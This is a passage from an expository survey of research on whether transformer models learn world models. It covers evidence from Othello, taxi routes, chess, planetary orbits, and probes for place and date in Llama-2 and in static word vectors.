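A better objection is that a bag of heuristics lacks the *rule* for turning over discs. Anyone who knows that rule can apply it anywhere on the board, or on a larger board, but a model with separate rules for A4, B4 and C4 can't. Chawla and colleagues distinguish a representation of the current state from a model of how the state changes. Othello-GPT can represent the current state without having a general model of how it changes. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, and it means the two sides of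 the dispute are partly talking about different things.

It also leaves room for hidden failures. An edit inserts the altered board directly, so the good results on unreachable boards show that the later layers can find legal moves on a strange position, but not that the earlier layers would work out the right colours from a strange sequence of moves. Local rules could be reliable on ordinary games and fail on unusual ones, and Cao and colleagues note that the version trained on championship games does fail when other legal moves replace a few of its own.

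Garg mentions that a floor with rough rules for captures would be higher than 0.80. If we kept adding rules, the floor would eventually reach the probe's score, and we would give the probe no credit. But the program that sets such a floor would itself be tracking the board. At some point, a collection of simple predictors becomes a way of representing something rather than an alternative to it. Doctors who combine many imperfect signs to diagnose diabetes are still judging the patient's condition. What matters is whether the combined result stays accurate when the signs conflict.

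These results don't settle what the model's tokens refer to. A computer program generated the 20 million random games, so no physical discs or boards were involved. As with Twin Earth, the same lists of moves could also have come from something else, such as two people turning over playing cards by the same rules.

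## Taxi routes and chess games: when valid next moves mislead

Othello-GPT's top prediction is almost always legal, and edits to its hidden states show that it uses a representation of the board. The legal predictions alone would not have shown this, because in some games a model can predict valid moves nearly all the time without tracking the position.

### A game in which guessing works

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a variant of Connect Four to show how valid next moves can mislead. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns until it is full, even if someone gets four in a row. Players may choose any column that isn't full. The record of a game is a list of column numbers from 1 to 7, and the world state is the number of discs in each column.

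A model could ignore the list and always give each column a probability of one in seven. If the grid has 1,000 rows, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3 percent, of states. Every column is a valid move in those states, so the model passes a next-token test more than 99 percent of the time, even though its predictions don't depend on where the discs are.

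Vafa and colleagues prove that a model with a perfect score, meaning it gives a positive probability to exactly the valid tokens after every possible sequence, has recovered the rules completely. But a model can get a nearly perfect score without coming close to recovering the rules.

### Comparing continuations

Their remedy comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages. It applies to systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If two states really differ, some sequence of moves is allowed from one but not the other, though that sequence may be long. Vafa and colleagues show two boards in the column game that allow the same next moves and can be told apart only by sequences of at least four moves.

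They define the boundary between two states as the set of continuations in which every move but the last is valid from both states, and the last is valid from only one.

A grid with two columns and three rows is small enough to work through by hand. After the history 1 2, each column holds one disc. After the history 1 1, column 1 holds two discs and column 2 is empty. Both columns are open in both cases, so a next-token test can't separate the two histories. But the continuation 1 1 is valid after 1 2, where it fills column 1, and invalid after 1 1, where it would need a fourth row. The boundary contains six continuations:

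1 1, 1 2 1, 2 1 1, 1 2 2 1, 2 1 2 1, 2 2 1 1

In each of them, the last disc goes into column 1, which still has room after the history 1 2 but not after 1 1.

Vafa and colleagues use this idea to define three measures. *Distinction recall* is the share of continuations in the true boundary that the model correctly accepts after one history and rejects after the other. *Distinction precision* is the share of real differences among those the model draws between two histories. *Compression precision* applies to histories that lead to the same state, such as 1 2 and 2 1. The same continuations are valid after both histories, so a pair scores 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both and 0 if it doesn't.

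Suppose a model has learned the rule of thumb of rejecting a 1 if the last three moves were all 1s. After the history 1 1, it correctly rejects the continuation 1 1. It wrongly accepts the other five continuations it should reject, because a 2 interrupts the run of 1s, so its recall is one in six. It also treats the histories 1 2 and 2 1 differently. The continuation 1 1 1 overfills column 1 after either history, but the model accepts it after 1 2 and rejects it after 2 1, where it makes four 1s in a row.

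| Model | Compression precision (1 2 against 2 1) | Distinction recall (1 2 against 1 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts every move | 1 | 0 |
| Rejects a 1 after three 1s in a row | 0 | 1/6 |
| Counts the discs | 1 | 1 |

The model that accepts everything has perfect compression because it treats all histories alike, so neither measure is enough without the other.

Language models give every token a nonzero probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a token as accepted only if its probability is above 0.01. To test compression, they sample 30 continuations of one history in a pair and check whether the model accepts every token of each continuation when it follows the other history. If the model rejects any token, the pair scores 0.

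### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contains a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions such as N or SW, but not the intersections along the way. The world state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination.

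They built the routes in three ways. One set contains the shortest paths between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Another adds artificial traffic, so the best route between two points varies. The third consists of random walks. The table shows the best model for each set.

| Training routes | Valid next turn | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
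| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three trained models do very well on the older tests. Their validity scores round to 1.00, and a linear probe can usually read the current intersection from the last layer. The shortest-path model also finds the true shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs of intersections. But after two routes to the same place, it accepts the same continuations only a tenth of the time, and the random-walk model does so half the time. The random-walk model scores 100 percent on this compression test when only the next turn is compared, so the differences appear only further along the route.

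The scores depend heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.10, the random-walk model's compression score falls to 0.16. At 0.0001, it rises to 0.79, while its distinction scores stay at 0.97 or above. At 0.000001, compression reaches 0.99 but distinction recall drops to 0.11. No threshold makes the model perfect, as Vafa and colleagues point out, but at 0.0001 it looks much closer to a model that has learned the streets.

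They also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They had the model write routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, then ran an algorithm that uses real streets wherever it can. When a route takes a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm adds a false street, choosing the one that keeps the rest of the route valid for longest. The resulting map had streets that were labelled north-west but ran east, and others that would have to pass above other streets. As a control, the researchers took correct routes and changed turns at random, as often as the model makes mistakes. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

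The model's mistakes are therefore more than random slips. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model is very far from recovering the street map. But the drawing method assumes that each wrong turn corresponds to a false street. A driver with a perfect map who lost track of the taxi's position would also attempt impossible turns, and the method would draw those as false streets too.

Detours made the models less reliable at navigation, especially the shortest-path model. As each model wrote a route, the researchers sometimes replaced its chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely, always keeping the destination reachable. Replacing 1 percent of turns cut the shortest-path model's share of valid routes from 99 to 66 percent, and replacing 10 percent cut it to 6 percent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 93 percent of the time when they replaced half its turns, and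 51 percent when they replaced three quarters.

Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. In these puzzles, the state is the set of seating plans that the statements so far allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. Across eight models, compression precision ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. These results are for models from 2024 or earlier.

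### Real games and random ones

Vafa and colleagues tested the two versions of Othello-GPT and found the same advantage for random training data. The last column gives the results when they replaced 10 percent of the model's moves with random legal ones.

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games after detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
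| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A likely reason is that good players avoid bad moves, and efficient routes have few detours. Training on such data does little to teach a model the difference between an illegal move and a terrible one, because the data contain almost no examples of either. Health records are similarly selective, since doctors avoid treatments they expect to fail.

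Part of the gap may come from the measures. A good model of championship play *should* give a terrible but legal move a probability below 0.01, but the test then counts that move as rejected. The order of the moves may also reflect how well the two players play, which would be a good reason to predict different continuations from the same board. The detour results are stronger evidence because the model only has to choose legal moves of its own.

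The amount of data differs too. The random walks contain 4.7 billion tokens, compared with 1.7 billion for the routes with traffic and 120 million for the shortest paths. The random Othello games also far outnumber the championship ones. Chess offers a better comparison because researchers have trained chess models on large sets of both kinds of game.

### Trying to make a chess model break the rules

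Balogh and Jelasity (2026) ask in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* whether a chess model is *sound*. A model is sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves one available. A single counterexample shows that a model is not sound, and the test needs no probability threshold.

Soundness is a weaker standard than recovering the rules, because the model only has to find one legal move, not recognise them all. In a game where players may always pass, a model that always passed would be sound without representing anything. Balogh and Jelasity chose soundness because no learner can be sure of recovering even a fairly simple language exactly from examples alone, whereas producing only valid sequences is possible in theory.

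Researchers trained 24 transformers of 86 million parameters each, using six sets of chess games and four training methods. The sets contained random games, games played by the engine Stockfish and games between people. On ordinary test games, the models with the most training data chose legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time.

Balogh and Jelasity then had an opponent play white against each model. The opponent made only legal moves, but tried to reach a position in which the model would make an illegal move or wrongly declare the game over. They started 1,000 games from different ten-move openings in the model's training data. The table gives the results for a model trained by next-token prediction on 10 million random games.

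| How the opponent chooses its move | Games in which the model broke the rules (%) |
| --- | --- |
| To make the model give an illegal reply the highest possible probability | 97.2 |
| At random | 67.3 |
| To make a probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible | 54.1 |
| The legal move that the model rates least likely | 51.6 |
| The legal move that the model rates most likely | 17.2 |

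None of the 24 models was sound. The best strategy, which looks one move ahead for illegal replies, beat most of the models in nearly every game. Playing the move rated least likely, as Vafa and colleagues did for their detours, often worked no better than playing random moves. A model that does well on detours may therefore still be easy to beat with a better strategy.

Some of the failures reflect something other than ignorance of how pieces move. About half of the best strategy's successes against the model in the table came from making the model declare the game over too early. Other models lasted until about move 150, the maximum length of a training game, and then suddenly failed. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models don't represent the board independently of the game's length. A simpler explanation may be that these transformers learn a separate vector for each position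 in a sequence, and training never adjusted the vectors for positions beyond that length.

The model trained on 16 million human games seemed much sounder, since the best strategy beat it in just under 40 percent of games. But when Balogh and Jelasity replaced the familiar openings with 60 random legal moves, that figure rose to 86 percent. The model's sensible moves had apparently protected it by keeping the game in familiar positions.

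This only partly supports the case for random training data. Models trained on random chess games were better at identifying legal moves, as expected, since their data include all of them. But under most strategies, the model trained on human games broke the rules less often after random openings than the model trained on random games did after familiar ones. The comparison is rough because the two tests start at different stages of the game, but it gives no sign that random games produce a sounder chess model.

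### Does the decoded chessboard affect the moves?

Probes could read most of the board from these models, but Balogh and Jelasity conclude, for several reasons, that in most of the models the decoded board plays no causal part in predicting the next move. Making the probe's reading worse was a poor way to provoke illegal moves. When this strategy did succeed against the model trained on 10 million random games, only 14 percent of the illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe had read, so the model usually made its mistake even though the probe's board ruled the move out. Training a model to predict the board as well as the next move made the probe almost perfect but hardly improved soundness.

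They also found which small change to the last hidden state would most improve the probe's reading, and which would most improve the next-move prediction. The two changes were almost at right angles in every model.

These results are hard to reconcile with the Othello edits, where changing the model's internal representation of the board changed its moves. But Balogh and Jelasity did not edit the board, and they read it from the last layer, where the model has already had to turn whatever it represents into a prediction. The last layer can keep the board and the next move in separate directions even if earlier layers used the board to work out the move. Two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space will be nearly at right angles anyway. The experiments show that the board readout from the last layer has little to do with the model's mistakes. To show that the board has no causal role,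 Balogh and Jelasity would need to edit it at earlier layers, as the Othello researchers did.

### From orbits to forces

A world model should also help with new tasks. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits well enough to predict them, but Isaac Newton's laws also explain tides and falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a transformer trained to predict orbits had similarly learned laws that apply to other problems.

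The researchers train copies of a model on many small, made-up tasks in which the right answer depends only on the world state, then test how the copies generalize to new inputs. If the model has learned the state, the copies should give the same answer for inputs that share a state, and often different answers for inputs in different states. They call this an inductive bias probe, although it trains the model itself and does not read its hidden states.

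The transformer was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems and predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999. The researchers also trained copies of it on simple functions of a solar system's state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. These copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

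They then trained the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The predictions were poor. A program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which distance plays no part. When a simple method that had access to the true state made the predictions, the same search found Newton's law every time.

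Vafa and colleagues say the model acts as if it built a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for that, since this kind of search returns a formula even for predictions that follow no law. The poor predictions are harder to dismiss. The model could not have learned a planet's own mass from the trajectories, because it barely affects the orbit, but the researchers gave the model two correct force values for each test system, which left only the distance to account for.

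How they encoded the positions may be part of the problem. They cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the model the bins as tokens, so it had to learn from scratch which bins are neighbours. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the true layout of space was hard to recover from the vectors learned for such tokens. With simple assumptions built in, such as that space is smooth and that the recent past matters most, transformers did learn a Newtonian model. The amount of past input available to the transformer affected which kind of model it learned. The original failure therefore seems to come from that set-up and not from a general limit on what can be learned through prediction.

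The orbit study also tests Othello models, with mixed results. Models trained to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. In the small made-up tasks, too, models tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. But when the task was to say which colour had more discs, a transformer first trained to predict moves was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one without that training. The earlier training had evidently taught it something useful about the board beyond which moves were legal.

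### A good map and a lost taxi

Li and colleagues define a world model in terms of a network's internals, and contrast this with the taxi study's approach. They think the disputes are really about how systems work, and often about whether good performance will carry over to new conditions. By their definition, a model that gets lost after a detour may still have a map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map in the hidden states of the random-walk taxi model. For each intersection, they averaged the hidden states from every time the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. The resulting directions identified the current intersection with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. Probes could also usually decode where each legal turn would lead, even from intersections left out of the probes' training.

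The model uses these directions. In 200 test scenes, Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the direction for the taxi's real intersection and added the one for another intersection next to the destination. In 93 percent of the scenes, the model then chose the turn that leads from the new intersection to the destination. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it chose it 8 percent of the time when the edit used a random intersection's direction instead. They also found a "compass" that represents the destination's bearing. Removing it left almost all turns legal, but the share of rides to distant destinations that arrived fell from 94 to 23 percent.

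The model takes impossible turns because the directions that represent its thousands of intersections overlap. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far off, the signal for the current intersection becomes weak, and the signal for another can become stronger. The model then chooses a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not at the current one. Such situations made up only 0.1 percent of positions in the training data but accounted for more than half of the illegal turns in a rerun of the map-drawing test. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so many of these mix-ups still produce a legal turn. This means a model can group states by their legal moves, as the Othello models did, and still tell the states apart.

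In their reanalysis, Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection. The hidden states gave the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test. When they kept the routes the same and only moved the destination further away, the average score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. So a failure often means that the model gets lost later on, not that it treats the shared intersection as two different places.

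When they kept strengthening the signal for the correct intersection during each ride, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success after detours rose from 63 to 72 percent. This supports their explanation, but many failures remained, so the model still could not reliably use its map to give directions. The detours exposed this weakness, which probes and edits alone would have missed.

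For the models trained on efficient routes, the reanalysis found internal evidence of a poor map, consistent with the behavioural tests. The same method identified only 13 percent of intersections with 90 percent accuracy in the shortest-path model, and 17 percent in the model trained on routes with traffic. The location probe had scored 0.91 and 0.92 on these models, but those scores are averages over rides, so busy intersections count for more.

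A model can navigate better without having a better internal map. Beckmann and colleagues also studied a smaller model trained on random walks. It reached its destination after detours 78 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the large model, because it lost track of its location less often. However, edits to its location worked slightly less reliably, and its hidden states revealed fewer of the streets. Changing the training objective can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes transformers that also learn to predict their own next hidden state. On Manhattan rides, they reached a compression score of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for an ordinary transformer whose next turns were valid 100 percent of the time.

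## Cities and dates: how much of the map is already in the word counts

The taxi models learned the streets of one city from millions of routes through it. General language models learn about cities from encyclopaedias and news stories, which seldom mention coordinates. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) nevertheless tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2.

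They ran 186,669 names and headlines through the model and saved the hidden state at the last token of each. They then trained linear probes to predict where each place is, or the date for each person, work or headline. The table gives *R*² on test items for the smallest and largest versions of Llama-2 (7 and 70 billion parameters).

| Dataset | Items | Target | 7B | 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
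| World places | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| US places | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted their probes' predictions for places around the world, they got a recognisable map. Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better than linear ones. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made little difference, though putting ten random tokens before a name lowered the scores.

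They also saw that a probe could supply the geography itself, even if the model represented only which country each place is in. If Llama-2 had a separate direction for each country and no other information about location, a linear probe could learn to multiply each direction by that country's average latitude, and would then put every place at the centre of its country.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe without any places from one country, then used it to locate those places. They scored each prediction by the share of other places that the probe put closer to the target's true location, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the 70B model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when a country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the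 model has its own coordinates, which the probe converts into latitude and longitude. They concede that a hierarchy of groups that cut across national borders could give the same result.

### What the names give away

Some names reveal where a place is. The list of world places includes "Iowa's Dallas County", and even when a town's name doesn't include a state, its spelling often shows which language the founders spoke. To measure how much names alone can predict, Garg predicted the same targets from counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name. The resulting floors are below, with the share of the distance from each floor to a ceiling of 1 that the published probes cover.

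| Dataset | Floor from spelling | Share covered, 7B | Share covered, 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World places | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

For the world and the United States, spelling explains a good deal of the raw score, but the model accounts for most of what spelling leaves unexplained. For New York, the 70B model's score of 0.36 is within the spelling floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37), and the 7B model does worse than spelling. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the largest model did relatively best on New York, and suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of single cities. But many of the names contain a borough or a number, and a larger model may simply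 be better at using such clues.

Garg's floor is based only on the letters in the names, not on how people use them. A program that has only counted which words appear near "Marseille" might locate the city much more accurately.

### The same probes on fixed word vectors

A static word embedding gives each word one vector, computed from the words that usually appear near it in a large body of text, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with such vectors in place of Llama-2's hidden states, keeping the same probes and split of names into training and test sets. For names of several words, he averaged the words' vectors.

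Three standard sets of word vectors reached an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59 for world places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. These scores are well above zero but no better than Garg's spelling baselines, although Garg could also choose from more flexible predictors. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name is part of the reason the scores aren't higher, since the average for "George Washington" mixes the president with the state, the city and other people named George.

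Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own vector, computed from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The vector is still fixed, but it belongs to one particular place or person. The table covers the test items that have such a vector, and includes Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model than Llama-2.

| Source of the vectors | Latitude / longitude (*R*²) | Median error (km) | Year of death (*R*²) | Median error (years) |
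| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors match Pythia on places and come close to Llama-2 on years of death, as measured by *R*². The comparison favors the article vectors, because a language model has to identify the person or place from the name alone, and because the place names come from Wikipedia. Barenholtz presents the result as an existence proof that fixed word associations are enough for most of the probe's score once something has identified the place.

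He also looked for the words that carry the information. Names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places further west are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities. Names of southern places are closer to "madagascar" and "dengue". For some of these words, closeness to the word's vector correlates with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

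Static word vectors also reproduced much of the evidence in two recent studies of pain and emotion. In one test, a language model had written stories about twelve emotions without naming them. The stories still contained words associated with each emotion, so averaged word vectors identified the right one 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent by chance.

### The right country or the right spot

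Predictions can reach a high *R*² for coordinates with little geographic detail. Barenholtz tested a program that is given each place's country and predicts that country's average coordinates. It scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than Llama-2. A program given each person's century of death scored 1.00 to two decimal places. So nearly all of the score depends on getting the country or century right.

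He then measured how well each probe orders the places within a country. For latitude, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.06 for GloVe, 0.20 for Pythia and 0.35 for Llama-2. For years of death within a century, the correlation did not exceed 0.12 for any model or averaged word vector. Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage lies mostly in coarse sorting, which richer word associations would also improve, and that the advantage is smallest within countries and centuries, where a map or timeline should help most.

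That is a fair account of what the published scores measure, but it probably understates what Llama-2 represents. Getting the order within countries right does little to reduce the training error of a probe trained on world coordinates, because only about 4 percent of the variation in latitude is within countries. In one of his own tests, Barenholtz removed everything from Llama-2's hidden states that the country could predict, and trained a new probe on the rest. The new probe's *R*² was only 0.01, but its correlation within countries was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe.

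The two figures are consistent. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30 percent of the variation within countries, which is itself 4 percent of the total, so it accounts for about 1 percent of the total. When Barenholtz also removed whatever GloVe could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2's hidden states therefore contain a moderately good ordering of places within countries, and most of it isn't available from GloVe. The article vectors might also improve under the same treatment, so this doesn't show how much of the ordering goes beyond word associations.

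The same problem could affect a probe for blood sugar. If most of the variation is between patients with and without diabetes, the probe could score well by separating the two groups, without measuring how well a diabetic patient's blood sugar is controlled.

Barenholtz also left out whole continents, not just single countries. Every probe then did worse than always guessing the average coordinates. When the study left out whole periods of history, the language models kept a small advantage, with an *R*² of 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, while all the static vectors scored below zero. Both tests are severe; for example, a probe trained without any places in the Americas has to predict longitudes outside its training range.

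### Why word counts form circles and maps

Barenholtz shows that word associations contain geography, but not why a simple linear probe can read it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical explanation. It starts from what word-embedding methods compute. To a good approximation, they choose vectors *w* such that

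*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ ≈ log(*P*ᵢⱼ / *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

where *P*ᵢⱼ is how often words *i* and *j* occur near each other, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are how often each occurs at all. The right-hand side is zero if the two words meet as often as chance predicts, positive if they meet more often and negative if they meet less often.

Suppose this quantity depends only on how far apart two months are, so that it is the same for January and February as for June and July. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. As an invented example, let the quantity be 0.3 for a month with itself and fall by 0.1 for each month of separation, down to −0.3 for months half a year apart. Neighbouring months then occur together about 22 percent more often than by chance, and opposite months about 26 percent less often.

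We need twelve vectors with these dot products. We can try placing the months in order around a circle of radius 0.5, with 30 degrees between neighbours. The dot product of two of these vectors at an angle θ is 0.25 × cos θ.

| Months apart | Angle | Dot product needed | Dot product on the circle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0° | 0.3 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 30° | 0.2 | 0.217 |
| 2 | 60° | 0.1 | 0.125 |
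| 3 | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 120° | −0.1 | −0.125 |
| 5 | 150° | −0.2 | −0.217 |
| 6 | 180° | −0.3 | −0.250 |

Two dimensions already give a close match. Adding two smaller circles, on which the months go round three and five times a year, makes it exact. A method that searches for the best vectors will therefore find the calendar's circle from word counts alone.

Karkada and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the quantity depends only on the interval, the best vectors consist of waves like these, and how the quantity falls with distance determines the size of each wave. On Wikipedia it falls roughly exponentially, which makes the slowest waves the largest. Years don't wrap around as months do, so the years from 1700 to 2020 form an open curve instead of a circle. The curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years that they don't fit the pattern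 of other years.

Places vary in two dimensions, so they form a curved sheet, and the largest waves change slowly from one side of the map to the other. A linear probe can read a coordinate from these waves because a suitably weighted sum of enough of them is nearly a straight line. This may also help explain the failures on whole continents, since weights that work on one stretch of the waves may not work on another.

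The theory describes word embeddings, but the predicted shapes also appeared in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Gemma processes years digit by digit, so its states for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were more alike than the theory predicts. The static vector for "May" lies off the circle of months because the word is also a verb, but Gemma's state for it moved back towards the circle when the prompt made clear that it meant the month.

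The months form a circle in the right order even without information about how often they appear together. Karkada and colleagues showed this by setting the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance and recomputing the embeddings from the other counts. Other words carry information about the order of the months because their use varies by season. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

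### Two readings of the same counts

These results support the sceptic in one way, because a probe can recover much of a map, a timeline or a calendar from vectors that summarise only word counts. By the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, a network has not learned a world model if an equally simple function can extract that model from the data, so finding a rough map inside Llama-2 is no evidence that it learned a world model.

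But the counts have this structure because the world does. Karkada and colleagues explain the calendar's robustness with a hidden variable, the time of year, that makes some words more common in winter and others in summer. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) similarly traces geographic patterns in text to the local nature of people's experience. Two towns in the same valley share a river, a railway and a dialect, so people write about them in similar terms.

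The two readings are compatible, because the sceptic's point is about how little a learner needs to pick up the structure, while the reply is about where the structure came from. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, even a static vector for Marseille carries information about where the city is, which meets their first condition for representing the location. But a probe score doesn't show whether anything gives the vector the *function* of carrying that information.

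A map recovered from text also doesn't show that the places on it are real. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study that found the layout of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Tolkien's geography shaped his sentences much as real geography shapes a newspaper's. On the historical view, "Paris" differs from "Mordor" because people's use of "Paris" goes back to an actual city, and no probe can detect that connection.

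The map also lacks an orientation. In Karkada and colleagues' theory only distances matter, so a mirrored or upside-down map would fit the same counts. The probe's training labels determine which way is north. Wu and colleagues' equations about truth values had the same ambiguity. Words like "arctic" and "tropical" help distinguish the two ends of the map, but the model also learns those words only from counts.

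### Do models use the coordinates?

Barenholtz does not use interventions, because a static vector has no later layers that could use what it contains. Gurnee and Tegmark tried a few on single neurons. In one, they gave Llama-2-7B prompts saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19" and held a date-sensitive neuron at different values, which changed the predicted decade in every case. When they switched off a location-sensitive neuron, the model became much worse at continuing some texts, such as predicting "Europe" after a phrase about one of the tallest active volcanoes. They list only the contexts where predictions worsened most, so it is unclear how much the neuron usually matters.

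In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) had the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo complete sentences such as "… is located in the country of" while they edited its whole hidden state to move a probe's reading away from the true coordinates. Accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero. Moving the reading closer to the truth raised accuracy by only 0.18 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to the best it could do. But it was getting about half the answers wrong, so if it worked out the country from the coordinates, better coordinates should have helped more. The fall in accuracy may also reflect damage to the hidden state, because the edits pushed it further and further from the truth without aiming for any other location.

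An edit that moves a city to a chosen location is more informative than one with no target. Chen and colleagues changed GPT-Neo's internal state for Tokyo until the probe's output matched the coordinates of Buenos Aires. They then used a separate classifier, trained on the model's last layer, to score countries. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but the classifier's answer was still Japan. Because the scores came from this classifier, the experiment does not show what GPT-Neo itself would have written.

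*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical paper, discusses Chen and colleagues' study as an example of an intervention that bears on its question. It notes that the models were not trained on human ratings. This matters for Coelho Mollo and Millière's account because any function these states have must then come from predicting text, a route to content that they defend only tentatively.

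Heinzerling and Inui tested whether the size of an edit matters. They found directions in Llama-2 that track the model's own answers to questions such as when a person was born, and moved the hidden state along them in small steps. Without edits, the 13B model correctly answered that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. As they moved the state along one direction, the model's answer rose from 1880 to 2012, often staying the same between steps but never moving earlier. Across 100 people, the rank correlation between edit size and the year in the answer was 0.84. For longitude, it was 0.55.

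This is better evidence that the model uses an ordered quantity, because damage alone would not make the answers rise and fall with the edit. The quantity may not be specific to dates, though. The same edits shifted answers about properties they were not meant to change, with an average correlation of 0.58 in the 13B model, against 0.85 for the intended ones. Some of this is expected, since people born later also tend to die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suspect that part of what they found is a general direction from small numbers to large ones. One edit to the population of Zittau, a German town, changed the model's answer from 40,000 to 7.5 billion.

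None of these edits shows whether the model has a map or only a list of which country each city is in, because changing Tokyo's country to Argentina would shift the scores in the same way as changing its coordinates. A better test would move a town from northern to southern Italy, then ask the model which cities are nearby and what the winters are like.

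## Words for colours, directions and things in a scene

A map recovered from word counts has no orientation, so something other than the relations between words has to determine which way is north. Some experiments provide this extra information by showing a model how a few words apply to a described world, or by pairing a scene with what people say about it. They then test whether the model applies the right words.

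### Colour words and colour space

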